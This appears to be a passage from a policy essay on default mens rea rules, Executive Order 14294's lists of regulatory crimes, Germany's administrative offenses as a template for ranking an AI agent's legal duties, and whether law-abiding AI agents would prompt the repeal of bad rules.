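American reformers have focused less on ranking offenses than on two other remedies. One is a default mens rea rule, which adds a set mental element to any offense that doesn't specify one. The other is an official list of regulatory crimes, so that people can at least find out what they might be prosecuted for.

### How a default rule works

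Suppose a state makes it a crime to possess a bass shorter than 14 inches, sets a maximum of 60 days in jail, and doesn't mention a state of mind. Unless a default rule already settles what mental state, if any, the crime requires, a court has to work out what legislators intended, starting from the presumption of mens rea.

Under the Model Penal Code's default of recklessness, prosecutors would have to prove that the angler was aware of a substantial risk that the fish was too short and kept it anyway. An angler who relied on a misprinted ruler or carelessly never thought about the length would be acquitted. Not knowing the size limit would still be no defense.

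The Model Penal Code makes an exception to its guilty-mind requirement for "violations", minor offenses that carry only a fine or a similar penalty. Legislators can also impose strict liability in a statute outside the Code if they make that purpose plain, but the Code then downgrades the strict-liability version of the offense to a violation, so nobody would go to jail for an honest mistake.

| | Default state of mind | When strict liability survives | Main exclusions |
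|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code (1962) | Recklessness | Violations, or a plain legislative purpose | None by subject |
| Ohio (2014) | Recklessness | A plain legislative purpose | Traffic code |
| Michigan (2015) | Intent or knowledge | A plain legislative purpose | Penal, vehicle and public health codes, among others |

Before its 2014 law, Ohio required recklessness by default only when a whole section specified no state of mind. If a section specified a state of mind for one element, courts could impose strict liability for the others. The 2014 law applies the default to each element separately. It also voids any new crime for which legislators fail to specify a state of mind.

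Michigan's law excludes most well-known crimes, so it matters mainly for regulatory crimes in other statutes. Its default is also harder for prosecutors to satisfy than Ohio's. An angler who suspected the bass was short and kept it without measuring could be convicted under Ohio's default but probably not under Michigan's.

Nobody seems to have carefully measured how either law affects charges or convictions. The most visible effect in Ohio is that legislators now often add a sentence declaring that an offense is one of strict liability and that the 2014 requirement doesn't apply. That sentence does nothing for defendants, but it tells an AI agent which mental element applies, which the agent would otherwise have to infer when the statute doesn't specify one.

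### The bills in Congress

Senator Orrin Hatch introduced a federal default rule in 2015. President Obama's Justice Department opposed it, and the disagreement helped stall a bipartisan sentencing bill. Representative Andy Biggs introduced the current version, U.S. Congress' *Mens Rea Reform Act* (2025), in January 2025. According to Congress Docket's *Mens Rea Reform Act of 2025*, it covers both statutory and regulatory offenses and would generally require prosecutors to prove that the defendant acted knowingly with respect to each element. A House committee approved an amended version 15 to 13 that June, according to Open States' *Mens Rea Reform Act of 2025*. The bill doesn't seem to have advanced since.

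Counting crimes is less controversial than changing what prosecutors must prove. The House passed the Count the Crimes to Cut Act on December 1, 2025, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Count the Crimes to Cut Act*, 2025). The bill's sponsors say it would require the Justice Department to publish a report and database of all federal statutory crimes, and agencies to do the same for regulatory crimes (Office of Rep. Chip Roy, *Reps. Roy, McBath, Biggs, and Cohen Celebrate the Passing of Bipartisan Legislation*, 2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee sent the bill to the full Senate without amendment on April 14, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Count the Crimes to Cut Act*).

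The work would probably cost the public little. Congress's budget office (CBO, 2026) considered whether two agencies might cover it by raising the fees they charge the companies they regulate, and expected any extra cost to be small.

### Whether a default rule would protect corporations

Supporters of a default rule argue that people deserve fair notice, that an honest mistake shouldn't make anyone a criminal, and that legislators who want strict liability should have to say so. Opponents argue that the rule would shield corporations and make safety and environmental cases harder to prove. In a large company, a worker may notice a leaking valve while a manager decides whether to replace it, so prosecutors who must prove knowledge may be unable to show that either knew enough.

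The environmental part of this objection is weaker than it sounds, because most of the main pollution crimes already name a state of mind, as a memo by NACDL, the defense lawyers' association, shows. The Clean Air Act, for example, uses "knowingly" for most of its crimes and "negligently" for one. A rule that adds a state of mind only where a law names none would not change these crimes. It would not have prevented the two negligence cases that EPA's *Criminal Enforcement* reported in September 2026, one over a dairy discharge that killed fish for miles and the other over a chemical release and explosion that killed a worker.

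A default rule could still affect pollution cases if it applied to individual elements of an offense that already names a state of mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws* reports that courts disagree about whether environmental crimes are public welfare offenses, for which prosecutors may need to prove less knowledge. If the crime is "knowingly" violating a permit, one court might require proof only that a company knew what it was discharging, while another might also require proof that it knew the permit's limit. Depending on its wording, the default rule could settle that question in the company's favor.

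The objection is strongest for food and drugs. The federal misdemeanor of shipping adulterated or misbranded products has no stated mental element, and Joseph Dotterweich was convicted of it without proof that he knew about the shipments. A default rule requiring proof of knowledge would probably have prevented his conviction, unless Congress had exempted the offense. The rule would also protect a company that unknowingly sold contaminated food because it had not bothered to test it, though regulators could still seize the food.

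Uhlmann (2014), a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, studied pollution cases charged between 2005 and 2010. For nearly every defendant, he found at least one of four aggravating factors: significant harm, deception, operating outside the regulatory system, or repeated violations. This suggests prosecutors seldom charged people for technical slips. The finding supports opponents who think the reform is unnecessary, but it also weakens their warning that many cases would fail, since someone who deceives inspectors usually knows what he is hiding. A careless company, however, can cause significant harm without knowing anything was wrong.

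A default of negligence would address most of both sides' concerns. It would protect the angler with the misprinted ruler and still allow prosecutors to charge a food company that didn't test its products. It would resemble Canada's defense of reasonable care, except that prosecutors would have to prove carelessness rather than defendants disprove it.

### Executive Order 14294

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14294* on May 9, 2025. It defines a criminal regulatory offense as a federal regulation "enforceable by a criminal penalty". Agencies had 365 days to post online a list of every such offense, with its penalties and the mental state it requires. They must update the list at least once a year.

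The order "strongly discouraged" criminal enforcement of offenses missing from the lists. It also made prosecution of strict liability offenses a last resort and told agencies to consider civil or administrative penalties instead. It said prosecutors should concentrate on people who knew that their conduct was unlawful. The order doesn't apply to immigration, national security or defense, so it probably doesn't cover most sanctions and export controls.

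When a new regulation has criminal consequences, the agency should say so in the text and state a mental element for each part of the offense. If an agency proposes a strict liability crime, the White House office that reviews major regulations must examine it. Each agency must also determine whether it can adopt its own default mens rea rule. Its power to do so may be limited, because an agency cannot change a mental state that Congress has set.

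The order creates no enforceable rights, so a judge would not dismiss a charge just because the offense was missing from a list. A later president could also revoke the order, as President Biden did in May 2021 with a similar one that Trump had issued that January. Someone who breaks an unlisted rule today could therefore face a prosecutor with a different policy before the usual five-year limit on federal charges expires.

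Latham & Watkins' *Key Insights on President Trump's Executive Order Limiting Criminal Enforcement* (2025) predicts fewer misdemeanor cases over food and drugs but little change elsewhere, because most other regulatory crimes already require a guilty mind. That prediction is plausible, but the firm also argues that wildlife regulations under the Lacey Act fall outside the order because the statute requires knowledge for criminal penalties. This seems wrong, because the order covers any regulation enforceable by a criminal penalty, whatever mental state the offense requires, and the Lacey Act's misdemeanor requires only a failure to take due care.

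### What the agencies listed

In November 2025, the Justice Department gave agencies a model spreadsheet and guidance on what to include in their lists. It published its own list of 62 offenses on April 28, 2026. The department had told its components to give priority to offenses they had enforced, threatened to enforce or intended to enforce. Its drug and firearms agencies then identified offenses that "might be considered" to qualify. The list is closer to a statement of enforcement priorities than to an inventory.

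The federal health department (HHS, 2026) listed 26 offenses, including 14 from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Seven of the FDA offenses are strict liability, and the other seven require either intent to defraud or mislead, or a previous conviction. The FDA may have listed seven items twice, once as a misdemeanor and once as a felony, which would explain the even split.

Fourteen entries can't cover each of the FDA's criminally enforceable rules. The agency has hundreds of rules on what foods must contain and what labels must show. Breaking many of them makes a product "misbranded", and shipping a misbranded product is a crime. The list must either group these rules under broad headings or leave most of them out, so an agent could not use it to check whether a specific product, such as a jar of jam, complies.

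The health department's report also gives no mental state for five of the 26 offenses it covers. It lists the mental state as "not defined" for three offenses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The other two concern rules that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the FDA manage jointly, and the NIH left their interpretation to the FDA. The CDC had recommended leaving out one of its three offenses because customs officials would enforce it. Another entry in the report mixes criminal statutes with the False Claims Act, whose penalties are civil.

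The EPA organized its list by statute. According to Liskow's *EPA Releases Report on Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026), the list covers eleven statutes, including the Clean Air Act and the Noise Control Act, and gives the penalties and mental state for each offense. The EPA counted a regulation even when the mental state comes from the statute that enforces it. This approach fits the order's definition better than Latham & Watkins' reading does.

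The three lists that matter most for the guitar seem harder to find online. The Department of the Interior, which includes the Fish and Wildlife Service, promised its list by May 9, 2026, as did the Department of Agriculture (USDA 2025), which handles plant health and some food rules. The Department of Transportation also promised a list in its *Guidance on DOT Referrals for Potential Criminal Enforcement* (2025). An agent that cannot find these lists could not safely assume that officials had left a wildlife or shipping rule off them.

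The agencies also published their lists in formats that vary in how easily software can use them. CFPB's *Executive Order 14294 Report*, from the consumer finance bureau, comes with a separate worksheet. The Department of Education's *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulation* (2026) has its list in a table on a web page, while NRC's *Executive Order 14294* (2026), from the nuclear regulator, consists of PDF files in a document archive. HHS's summary page refers readers to the full report for the complete list, but the report mostly gives totals for each division and identifies only three regulations by number. HHS also links to "response data," which may be more useful to software than the report.

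Because the Justice Department gave every agency the same spreadsheet, the White House could combine the completed copies into one public file with little extra work. A useful file would give each regulation's exact citation, the statute that makes violating it a crime, the mental state required for each element of the offense, and the date of the last change. It would also mark entries that cover a group of rules, so that an AI agent would be prompted to look up the individual rules.

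### What the reforms change for an agent

A default mens rea rule limits punishment but does not change what the law prohibits. If the default required knowledge, the seafood dealer who unknowingly bought ten illegal crates of lobster would have a good defense to criminal charges. Officials could still confiscate the lobsters, and a civil penalty might still apply. An agent that saw an undersized lobster in a photograph would have the same reason to refuse the crate with or without the default rule.

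However, a default of knowledge could make agents less careful. Crimes that require knowledge already give a principal a reason not to let his agent investigate, and the default would extend that reason to every offense that doesn't specify a mental state. It would also make more cases depend on whether a company "knows" what is in a document that only its agent has read. A default of recklessness would reduce the problem a little, because a principal who sees a warning can't safely ignore it. Negligence would reduce it most, because failing to make an obvious check can be enough for guilt.

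The order's labeling requirement may help agents more than the lists do. STARA often misclassified civil provisions as crimes when it lacked the surrounding text, and a label in the regulation itself would prevent many of these errors. But the requirement applies only to rules proposed or issued since May 2025, so most of the Code of Federal Regulations will remain unlabeled for years.

An agent could use a good list to decide where to spend its effort. If an entry showed that an offense carried strict liability, the agent would know that an honest mistake was no defense and could recommend paying for a better check, such as a laboratory test of the wood. Unlike an AI henchman, the agent should not treat an unlisted offense as safe to commit. The offense is still law, and many binding rules carry only civil penalties, so the list was never meant to include them.

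The charging factors are harder to apply to someone who uses an agent. Under the order, agencies deciding whether to refer a case to prosecutors should consider the harm, the defendant's potential gain, whether he was aware that the conduct was unlawful, and whether he had specialized knowledge, expertise or a license in the industry. The Justice Department adopted the same factors for its own charging decisions. Harm and potential gain would weigh against prosecuting a guitarist who imported one protected instrument, but not against prosecuting a firm whose agent repeated the mistake 10,000 times.

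Specialized knowledge is the difficult factor, because an AI agent may have read every wildlife regulation and may be better at finding them than most customs brokers. But the factor concerns the defendant's knowledge, and the defendant would be the guitarist. If access to an expert system counted as expertise, almost anyone who subscribed to one would be a specialist, and the factor would no longer distinguish professionals from amateurs.

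The argument is more persuasive against a wood-importing company that uses an agent in place of a trained compliance officer. Prosecutors would count the officer's expertise against the company, and it would be odd to treat the company as a novice because it replaced him with software. The Justice Department could settle the point by stating that an agent's knowledge counts against a business that relies on it in a regulated trade, but not against an occasional user whom the agent never warned.

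## Administrative offenses as a model for ranking an AI's legal duties

German law separates crimes from a lower class of offenses called *Ordnungswidrigkeiten*, for which officials impose fines without a criminal conviction. The English translation of the statute uses the term "regulatory offences" for what lawyers elsewhere call administrative offenses. Most parking and speeding breaches belong to this class. *Administrative offences*, a German law firm's guide, also lists food law and registration law as fields with such offenses. A developer could use a similar division to decide how thoroughly an agent should search for a rule and when it should stop work.

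### How Germany punishes administrative offenses

Germany's general rules on administrative offenses are in the *Act on Regulatory Offences* (OWiG, 1987), while other statutes define the individual offenses. Suppose a café owner in Leipzig puts two tables on the pavement without a permit, and a statute allows a fine for doing so intentionally or negligently. The case would go as follows.

1. The authority checks that a statute already allowed a fine when she put the tables out. Unless that statute sets other limits, the fine is between €5 and €1,000.
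2. It considers her state of mind. Only intentional breaches count unless the statute expressly covers negligence, as this one does. If the statute sets a single maximum for both, the maximum for negligence is half of it.
3. It considers any mistake. If she thought the tables stood on her own land, she did not act intentionally, but she may have been negligent. If she did not know that she needed a permit, she is not to blame if she could not have avoided the error.
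4. It decides whether to pursue her. It has "duty-bound discretion", which means that it may drop the case but needs a proper reason for its choice. For a trivial breach it can issue a caution, alone or with a payment of €5 to €55. If she accepts the caution and pays on time, the matter is closed.
5. Otherwise it lets her comment and then sends a notice of the fine. She has two weeks to object. If the authority stands by the notice, a single judge of the local court decides, and the result may be worse for her than the original fine.

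A city office or another administrative authority normally handles all of this except the court stage. It must pass the case to prosecutors if it finds signs of a crime. If the same act is both a crime and an administrative offense, the criminal law applies. Officials investigating an administrative offense cannot arrest a suspect or seize her mail.

The second and third steps matter most for an agent. German law has no counterpart here to American strict liability, and it excuses some people who did not know the rule. An agent's record of a careful search could help show that an error was unavoidable. But, as with due care under the Lacey Act, easy legal search may lead courts to expect more.

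### Italy and Britain

In 1981, Italy turned many crimes that carried only a fine into administrative offenses and added general rules like Germany's, except that negligence is normally enough for liability. A 2016 decree converted more fine-only crimes but left out several subjects, including the environment, food, building and safety at work. Legislators evidently did not think the penalty alone showed which offenses were minor. Conversion also raised some fines, from a criminal maximum of €5,000 to an administrative range of €5,000 to €10,000.

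Britain kept its regulatory offenses as crimes but gave regulators another way to punish them. The law professor Richard Macrory recommended this in a 2006 review for the government, and Parliament passed a statute based on the review in 2008. A regulator with these powers can impose a financial penalty instead of prosecuting if it is satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the business committed the offense. The business can appeal to a tribunal.

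The British approach is less useful for ranking an agent's duties because the regulator chooses between a penalty and a prosecution after the breach. In Germany, an agent can usually look up beforehand whether a breach would be a crime. The Model Penal Code's "violations" are closer to Germany's administrative offenses, because a violation is not a crime and a conviction for one does not carry the legal disadvantages of a criminal record.

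### A new label does not remove the right to a fair trial

In 1978 Abdulbaki Öztürk, a Turkish car worker living in Germany, drove into a parked car. The local authority fined him 60 marks for careless driving. He objected, attended a court hearing with an interpreter, and then withdrew his objection. The court charged him 63.90 marks for the interpreter.

The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a free interpreter to anyone "charged with a criminal offence" who needs one. Germany argued that Öztürk had faced no such charge, because its legislators had removed minor traffic offenses from the criminal law. In European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the judges applied three tests from *Engel* (1976), a case about Dutch conscripts whose punishments the Netherlands had classed as disciplinary:

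- whether national law treats the offense as criminal
- the nature of the offense
- the nature and severity of the possible penalty

The first test favored Germany, but the judges gave it little weight. They reasoned that a government could otherwise escape the Convention by renaming its crimes. The second test decided the case despite the small fine, because the traffic rule applied to all road users and the fine was meant to punish and deter.

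The judges voted 13 to 5 that the guarantee applied, and 12 to 6 that Germany had violated it. Rudolf Bernhardt, the German judge on the European Court of Human Rights, accepted the three tests but dissented from the result. The European Commission of Human Rights later noted that the Court had confirmed its view in another German traffic case, *Lutz*.

The judges left the German system in place because officials may impose fines as long as the person can take the case to a proper court. They saw good reason for this where minor offenses are so numerous. Germany had told them that each year its authorities issued about five million fines and more than 15 million cautions with a payment.

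*Öztürk* also affects how an agent should handle its principal's mail. When a German authority invites the principal to comment on an alleged offense, he may decline to answer. An agent that replied at once with a full and honest account could confess on his behalf before he knew about the letter. The agent should tell him about the letter, the deadline and his right to stay silent, and let him decide whether to reply.

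### A template with three levels

Nobody seems to have proposed sorting an AI agent's duties by these categories. O'Keefe and colleagues come closest, writing that it matters much more for an agent to refrain from murder than from jaywalking. They list which laws an agent should follow as a question for future research. In their workshop report, they add that a developer must also decide whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose. Kolt and colleagues suggest putting rules for each jurisdiction into training data, system prompts and the documents that describe a model's behavior. A developer would put a ranking in the same places.

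The template below is a proposal based on the German division. It adds a third level for duties such as filing a form, which German law does not separate from other administrative offenses.

| | Crimes | Administrative offenses | Minor formal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard the agent searches | Until the risk is very small | As much as the stakes justify | Only in the course of other work |
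| If the act is clearly illegal | Refuses all work that furthers it | Refuses the illegal step and looks for a lawful one | Meets the duty if this is cheap, otherwise tells the user |
| If real doubt remains | Does not go ahead | Warns the user, who decides | Carries on |

A duty belongs in the last column only if missing the deadline harms nobody and late performance fully corrects the lapse. The middle column applies by default, with exceptions for emergencies and for tolerances that officials have published, but not for a user's offer to pay the fine.

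The main advantage of this template is that legislators have done much of the ranking, so the result has more legitimacy than a developer's opinion of which rules matter.

The template does not give the agent a German official's discretion to drop a case, because the agent works for the café owner, not the public.

### Dumping, registering and parking

Suppose a German landlord asks an AI agent to hire someone to clear rubble from an old building, including roofing sheets that may contain asbestos. Most hauliers quote about €900, but one offers to take everything for €150, which suggests that he will dump it. Leaving ordinary rubbish in the woods is usually an administrative offense in Germany, while dumping waste that could cause lasting pollution of soil or water is a crime.

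The agent should treat the sheets as hazardous until a laboratory test or the building's records show otherwise. It should hire only a haulier with the right permit, and stop if it can't find one. If the load were a sofa, the agent could accept a haulier who named a licensed disposal site, without checking further. The template changes how much checking the agent does, but in neither case could the agent book a haulier it knew would dump the load.

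A late address registration is an easier case. People who move within Germany generally have two weeks to register their new address, and the fine for failing to do so can reach €1,000. Suppose the agent is applying for a resident's parking permit on day 40 and notices that the user hasn't registered. It should book the earliest appointment, tell him that he is late, and carry on with his other tasks. Refusing to order his broadband until he had registered would help nobody. But the agent must not give the office a false moving date to hide the delay, because making a false statement to officials is more serious than breaching a minor formal duty.

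An employer commits an administrative offense under the German *Ordinance on Safety and Health Protection at Workplaces Involving Biological Agents* by intentionally or negligently failing to carry out a risk assessment in time. Until it is done, employees may handle dangerous microbes without anyone having assessed the risk. Completing the assessment later would not undo an infection, so the duty belongs in the middle column even though the offense resembles a late registration.

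Parking rules belong in the same category. Suppose an agent directs a delivery van, and the driver could either stop in a cycle lane for four minutes or use a legal space that adds eight minutes to the trip. The agent should choose the legal space, because leaving the cycle lane after four minutes doesn't help a cyclist whom the van has already forced into traffic. The agent needs to read the signs and the city's parking map, but it doesn't need a lawyer's opinion. If two signs conflict, it can tell the driver and let her decide.

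This answer adds little time to one delivery, but if every one of 60 stops took eight extra minutes, the van would need eight more hours a day. The agent should then tell the company that it can't make all the deliveries lawfully with one van, and suggest cargo bikes, delivery at night or a request to the city for loading bays. Some companies would switch to a less scrupulous agent. The only good remedy under the template is for regulators to apply the same requirements to every delivery company's software.

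### When the label is misleading

Competition and data protection law provide the strongest evidence against relying on the label "administrative". The European Union can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for fixing prices, and the governing regulation expressly classifies these fines as non-criminal. Under EU data protection law, the most serious breaches carry fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and in 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion. An agent that treated these breaches like parking violations because they share a label would take far too little care to avoid them.

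A developer can correct this by moving an offense to the first column if the possible harm or the maximum penalty is very large. The adjustment should work only upward, because a small fine does not prove that a breach is harmless. Stated maximums can also understate the penalty, because the German Act requires the fine to exceed what the offender gained, even if that takes it above the statutory limit.

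The three *Engel* tests are a useful checklist for these adjustments because they cover the offense and the penalty, not just the label. But a developer should not copy the Court's answers, because the judges were deciding who deserves a fair trial. For that purpose, they treated a 60-mark fine for careless driving as criminal. An agent that used the same standard would move nearly every traffic rule to the first column, and its ranking would no longer separate minor offenses from serious ones.

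Countries also label the same act differently. Price fixing is mostly an administrative offense in Germany, but in the United States it is a felony with a maximum of ten years in prison. In 1984 the great majority of the states bound by the Convention still treated driving like Öztürk's as a crime. An agent that prices goods in both Germany and the United States could follow each country's rules on what is allowed and use the stricter country's classification to decide how carefully to check its compliance. This is safe, but for the German sales it replaces the German parliament's ranking with the American one, which weakens the argument from legitimacy.

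Administrative offenses are hardest to use as a template in the United States. Many states treat minor traffic breaches as civil infractions, but federal law has no general class of administrative offenses, and breaking even a minor federal rule, such as the one on the meat content of spaghetti sauce, can be a crime. A developer would have to sort federal offenses by their substance, without a legislature's ranking to rely on.

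Under federal law, the same act can also fall in either of two columns, depending on what the buyer knows. The Endangered Species Act makes only knowing violations criminal, so buying the guitar from Lisbon starts in the middle column. It moves to the first if the dealer sends an invoice that names Brazilian rosewood and includes no permit. Like the belief-based threshold, this rule could favor an agent that never asks what the wood is, so the duty to search reasonably has to apply before anyone knows.

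### Prices and prohibitions

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the law professor Robert Cooter distinguished prices from sanctions. A price is money a person must pay to do something permitted, such as parking at a meter, while a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. The distinction bears on an objection a company might raise, that a fine is simply the price of breaking a rule. Cooter argued that officials should set prices when they can measure the harm an activity causes but don't know how much of the activity is desirable. They should use sanctions when they know what people ought to do but can't measure the harm of people not doing it.

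German administrative fines are sanctions by this definition, because they must exceed the offender's gain, whereas a price should depend on the harm to others. But dumping can still be profitable under this rule. The landlord saves €750 by using the cheap haulier. If one dumper in ten is caught and fined €1,500, the average cost is €150. An agent that treated the fine as a price would therefore choose to dump the rubble, which is why the template requires it to treat the dumping rule as a prohibition.

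Sometimes the law lets people pay to do something without breaking a rule. London's congestion charge works this way, so an agent can compare the charge with the cost of another route. New York's treatment of delivery companies is less clear. The city reduces parking fines for companies that give up their right to contest tickets, which makes a ticket look like a regular business expense. But the city still classes the stops as violations, so an agent should avoid them unless the city starts selling permission to make them.

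## Whether obedient AI would lead legislatures to remove bad rules

New York would be more likely to sell delivery companies permission to stop if their software refused to stop illegally, because the companies would then have to ask for a change. A general version of this argument holds that obedient AI would gradually clear bad rules out of the law:

1. Agents obey rules that people ignore, or tell their principals about them.
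2. The cost of each rule becomes visible.
3. The people who bear the cost demand a change.
4. Legislators repeal or amend the rule.

If this is right, the burden of strict compliance would be temporary, and developers would have less reason to let agents ignore minor rules.

### Grant's remark

The idea that strict enforcement leads to the repeal of bad laws is much older than AI. In his inaugural address of March 1869, President Ulysses Grant said he knew no way to secure the repeal of bad laws "so effective as their stringent execution". He had just promised to execute every law faithfully whether he approved of it or not, so the remark was mainly a reason for a president to enforce laws he disliked. Grant gave no example of a law that had been repealed this way.

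Grant was also talking about government enforcement, which falls on everyone, including people with influence. An obedient agent imposes a rule only on its user. The guitarist can also switch to a more lenient agent, an option that a merchant facing government enforcement in 1869 didn't have.

### Speed cameras in Ontario

Traffic cameras partly test the last three steps, because they enforce a widely ignored rule against almost every driver who passes. Toronto began using speed cameras in 2020, mostly near schools, and had 150 of them by 2025. That autumn Ontario's government banned cities from using them. Global News (2025) reported that the ban was part of a bill to cut red tape and would become law two weeks after its introduction.

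The cameras made the burden of the speed limits visible, and drivers complained. But Premier Doug Ford blamed the cities, which he said wanted to "gouge the public" (CP24, 2025). He recommended speed bumps and raised crossings instead, which would slow drivers without changing the limits. Mississauga, a city next to Toronto, reminded residents that the limits still applied (City of Mississauga, *Just because there are no speed cameras*, 2025).

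The City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026) compares vehicle speeds at 104 sites before and after the cameras stopped working. Adding up its speed categories gives the share of vehicles above the limit.

| Posted limit | Sites | Speeding with cameras | Speeding after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 | 37.5% | 71.1% |
| 40 km/h | 53 | 19.2% | 38.6% |
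| 50 km/h or more | 38 | 15.9% | 41.5% |
| All | 104 | 20.4% | 43.8% |

These are early results from three-day measurements, produced by staff who had run the camera program. Some of the measurements were checked against camera data from the same days, and they differed by less than 1 km/h, far too little to explain the change. Ontario ended up with limits that more drivers break, the opposite of what one would expect from Grant's remark. That doesn't make the limits bad, since most of the cameras stood near schools.

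Ten US states prohibit speed cameras and nine prohibit red-light cameras, according to GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices. The red-light bans show more clearly that legislators objected to the method of enforcement rather than the rule, because hardly anyone thinks drivers should be free to run red lights.

But a backlash isn't inevitable. Nineteen states have passed laws permitting speed cameras, and IIHS's *U.S. speed camera communities* (2026) counted 342 communities with speed camera programs in January 2026. MultiState reports that Maryland, Massachusetts and New York expanded automated enforcement in 2025. Drivers may also adjust to the rule by slowing down, which leaves them less reason to campaign against it. An evaluation by a Toronto hospital and a university found that the city's cameras had cut the share of speeding vehicles by 45 percent.

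### Higher limits in Washington, D.C.

Strict enforcement helped change a rule in Washington, D.C. In November 2012, Mayor Vincent Gray raised the speed limits on parts of two roads. The limit on one of them, DC 295, had switched between 45 and 50 mph, which the Washington Examiner's *Vincent Gray raises the speed limit on 295 and Benning Road NE* (2012) called a headache for drivers trying to avoid camera tickets. Gray said the city needed realistic expectations of drivers if it wanted them to respect its traffic laws.

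A few weeks later Gray raised the limits on five more road sections by 5 mph each. Speed cameras monitored all five, according to the Washington Examiner's *Vince Gray raises speed limit on 5 more D.C. streets* (2012). The cameras angered drivers, but they also provided evidence for raising limits. CBS News' *D.C. To Raise Speed Limits On Major Commuter Routes* reports that a study using them had found that higher limits would not reduce safety.

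Drivers who objected to these speed limits had advantages that people with a grievance against a federal crime usually lack. Gray could change the limits by emergency rule, without a vote of the legislature, and many people had been ticketed. He said that residents had asked him to reconsider the limits, according to the Bates Area Civic Association's *Mayor Gray Announces Emergency Rulemaking to Raise Speed Limit* (2012). Even so, part of his response was to soften enforcement by cutting some camera fines, DCist reported.

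Obedient AI could make a bad speed limit harder to change, because it would remove the evidence that engineers use to show that the limit is too low. When engineers choose a limit, they often look at the 85th percentile speed, which 85 percent of drivers do not exceed. On one stretch of road in Washington this was 41 mph in 2006 and 36 mph in 2010, and DCist reported that by this standard the limit should have been 35. But if obedient AI drove 85 percent of the cars on a road, the 85th percentile could never be above the limit, however unreasonably low the limit was.

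### How the process could stall

The first obstacle is that users may blame the agent rather than the law. Ontario needed a statute to get rid of its cameras, but a family whose agent won't arrange cash wages for a nanny can pay her in cash themselves, and no legislator will hear about it. Regulators would probably have to make every agent obey the same rules, as with delivery software.

An agent can show the burden of a rule more precisely than a camera can. It could tell the dumpling cook that the rule against home cooking will cost her $4,600 a year, and a developer could publish totals showing which rules most often delay or prevent its users' work. Legislators rarely get such information now.

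But agents would also make many rules cheaper to obey, which would reduce the pressure to repeal them. Suppose a city requires a form that takes each of 10,000 businesses two hours a year. At $30 an hour, the form costs them $600,000 a year. If agents cut the time to two minutes, the cost falls to $10,000, or $1 per business, and businesses would have little reason to lobby against it. Legislators could then add a hundred similar forms with little resistance, and a business without an agent would have to spend 200 more hours a year on them.

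Someone may still defend the rule when its cost stays high. Restaurants that already pay for licensed kitchens would prefer the cook to pay for one too, and they probably have a trade association to speak for them. The agent's published totals would show what the rule costs the cook but not how many cases of food poisoning it prevents, so the totals could help to remove good rules as easily as bad ones.

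Legislators might also exempt only AI, by declaring that agents need not check or enforce a list of minor rules against their users. This would end most complaints about obstructive software, but the rules would still bind people, and an inspector could still fine the cook. This would resemble Ontario's solution, under which police can still ticket drivers for speeding.

### San Francisco's search for useless reports

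Governments can use AI more directly, to look for rules to repeal. San Francisco and Stanford RegLab used STARA to search the city's code and the resolutions of its Board of Supervisors, nearly 16 million words in all, for every provision that required a department to write a report.

According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025), STARA found 528 such requirements. Forty were unsuitable for change, for example because voters had approved them. The office asked departments which of the other 488 were obsolete, duplicated or no longer useful. In June 2025 it proposed deleting 140 and modifying 34, together 36 percent of the 488. One requirement called for a report every two years on newspaper rack zones, although the city had removed all the racks.

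Obedient AI probably wouldn't lead legislators to repeal, for example, the requirement to report every two years on nonexistent newspaper racks. Board President Rafael Mandelman pointed out that staff who skip a useless report technically violate the code, Mission Local (2026) reported. But skipping it has no consequences, so nobody demands repeal, and an AI agent that obeyed the rule could write the report with little effort.

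The number of reporting requirements grew from about 177 in 2000 to 528 in 2025, while city employment rose by only about 10 percent. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) note in *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* that the count leaves out requirements the city had already deleted, so the growth looks somewhat steeper than it was. The burden on staff evidently did little to restrain the people adding requirements, even before AI made reports less work to write.

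Passing the repeal took much longer than finding the reports. The ordinance had grown to 362 pages by June 2026, when the board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, complained that its official summary left out some changes and that she and her staff couldn't always tell what the ordinance was changing. Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Claude to understand it. The board postponed the vote for two weeks, passed an amended version 7–4 on July 14, and adopted it on July 21.

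According to San Francisco Public Press, the ordinance eliminates about 140 reports. The 2025 proposal had the same number, but the supervisors restored several requirements before they voted, so the final total may be lower.

### Who checked the proposals

STARA only listed the reports. City attorneys reviewed its results, and departments advised on which reports to cut. This was a sensible safeguard against software errors, but the departments had an interest in cutting reports that they had to produce themselves. Supervisor Shamann Walton complained that everyone except the public had had a chance to comment.

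The amendments suggest that he had a point. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the board restored a requirement to send twice-yearly figures on sexual harassment complaints to the city's Commission and Department on the Status of Women. Mission Local (2026) reports that the board also restored the sharing of domestic violence data. These reports are paperwork for the departments that compile them, but the recipients may have no other regular source for the figures.

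The reviewers also had to keep up with changes in the law. Melgar had asked whether the city still needed to track whether women were paid the same as men. The board then took the section on equal pay reports out of the draft ordinance, but this did not save the reports because, according to the minutes, an earlier ordinance had already removed the requirement and the draft was amending outdated text.

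The most serious dispute was over audits of the city's surveillance technology, because the ordinance required them every five years instead of every year. If a department began misusing a camera system a month after an audit, the next audit would come 11 months later under the old schedule and 59 months later under the new one. Officials who expect an audit next year may also behave better, even if nobody reads the result. Software that measured a report's value by how many people read it would not count this effect.

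### Ohio, Virginia and the federal government

Other governments have applied AI to rules that bind the public as well as officials, but their results are harder to judge. Ohio officials credit an AI search of the state's administrative code with helping them cut about two million words, though a word count doesn't show whether they removed burdens or only duplicate text. In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered an AI review of regulations and guidance to find contradictions, redundancy and requirements that go beyond the statutes. State agencies had already met his target of cutting regulatory requirements by a quarter, so the AI review did not cause most of that reduction.

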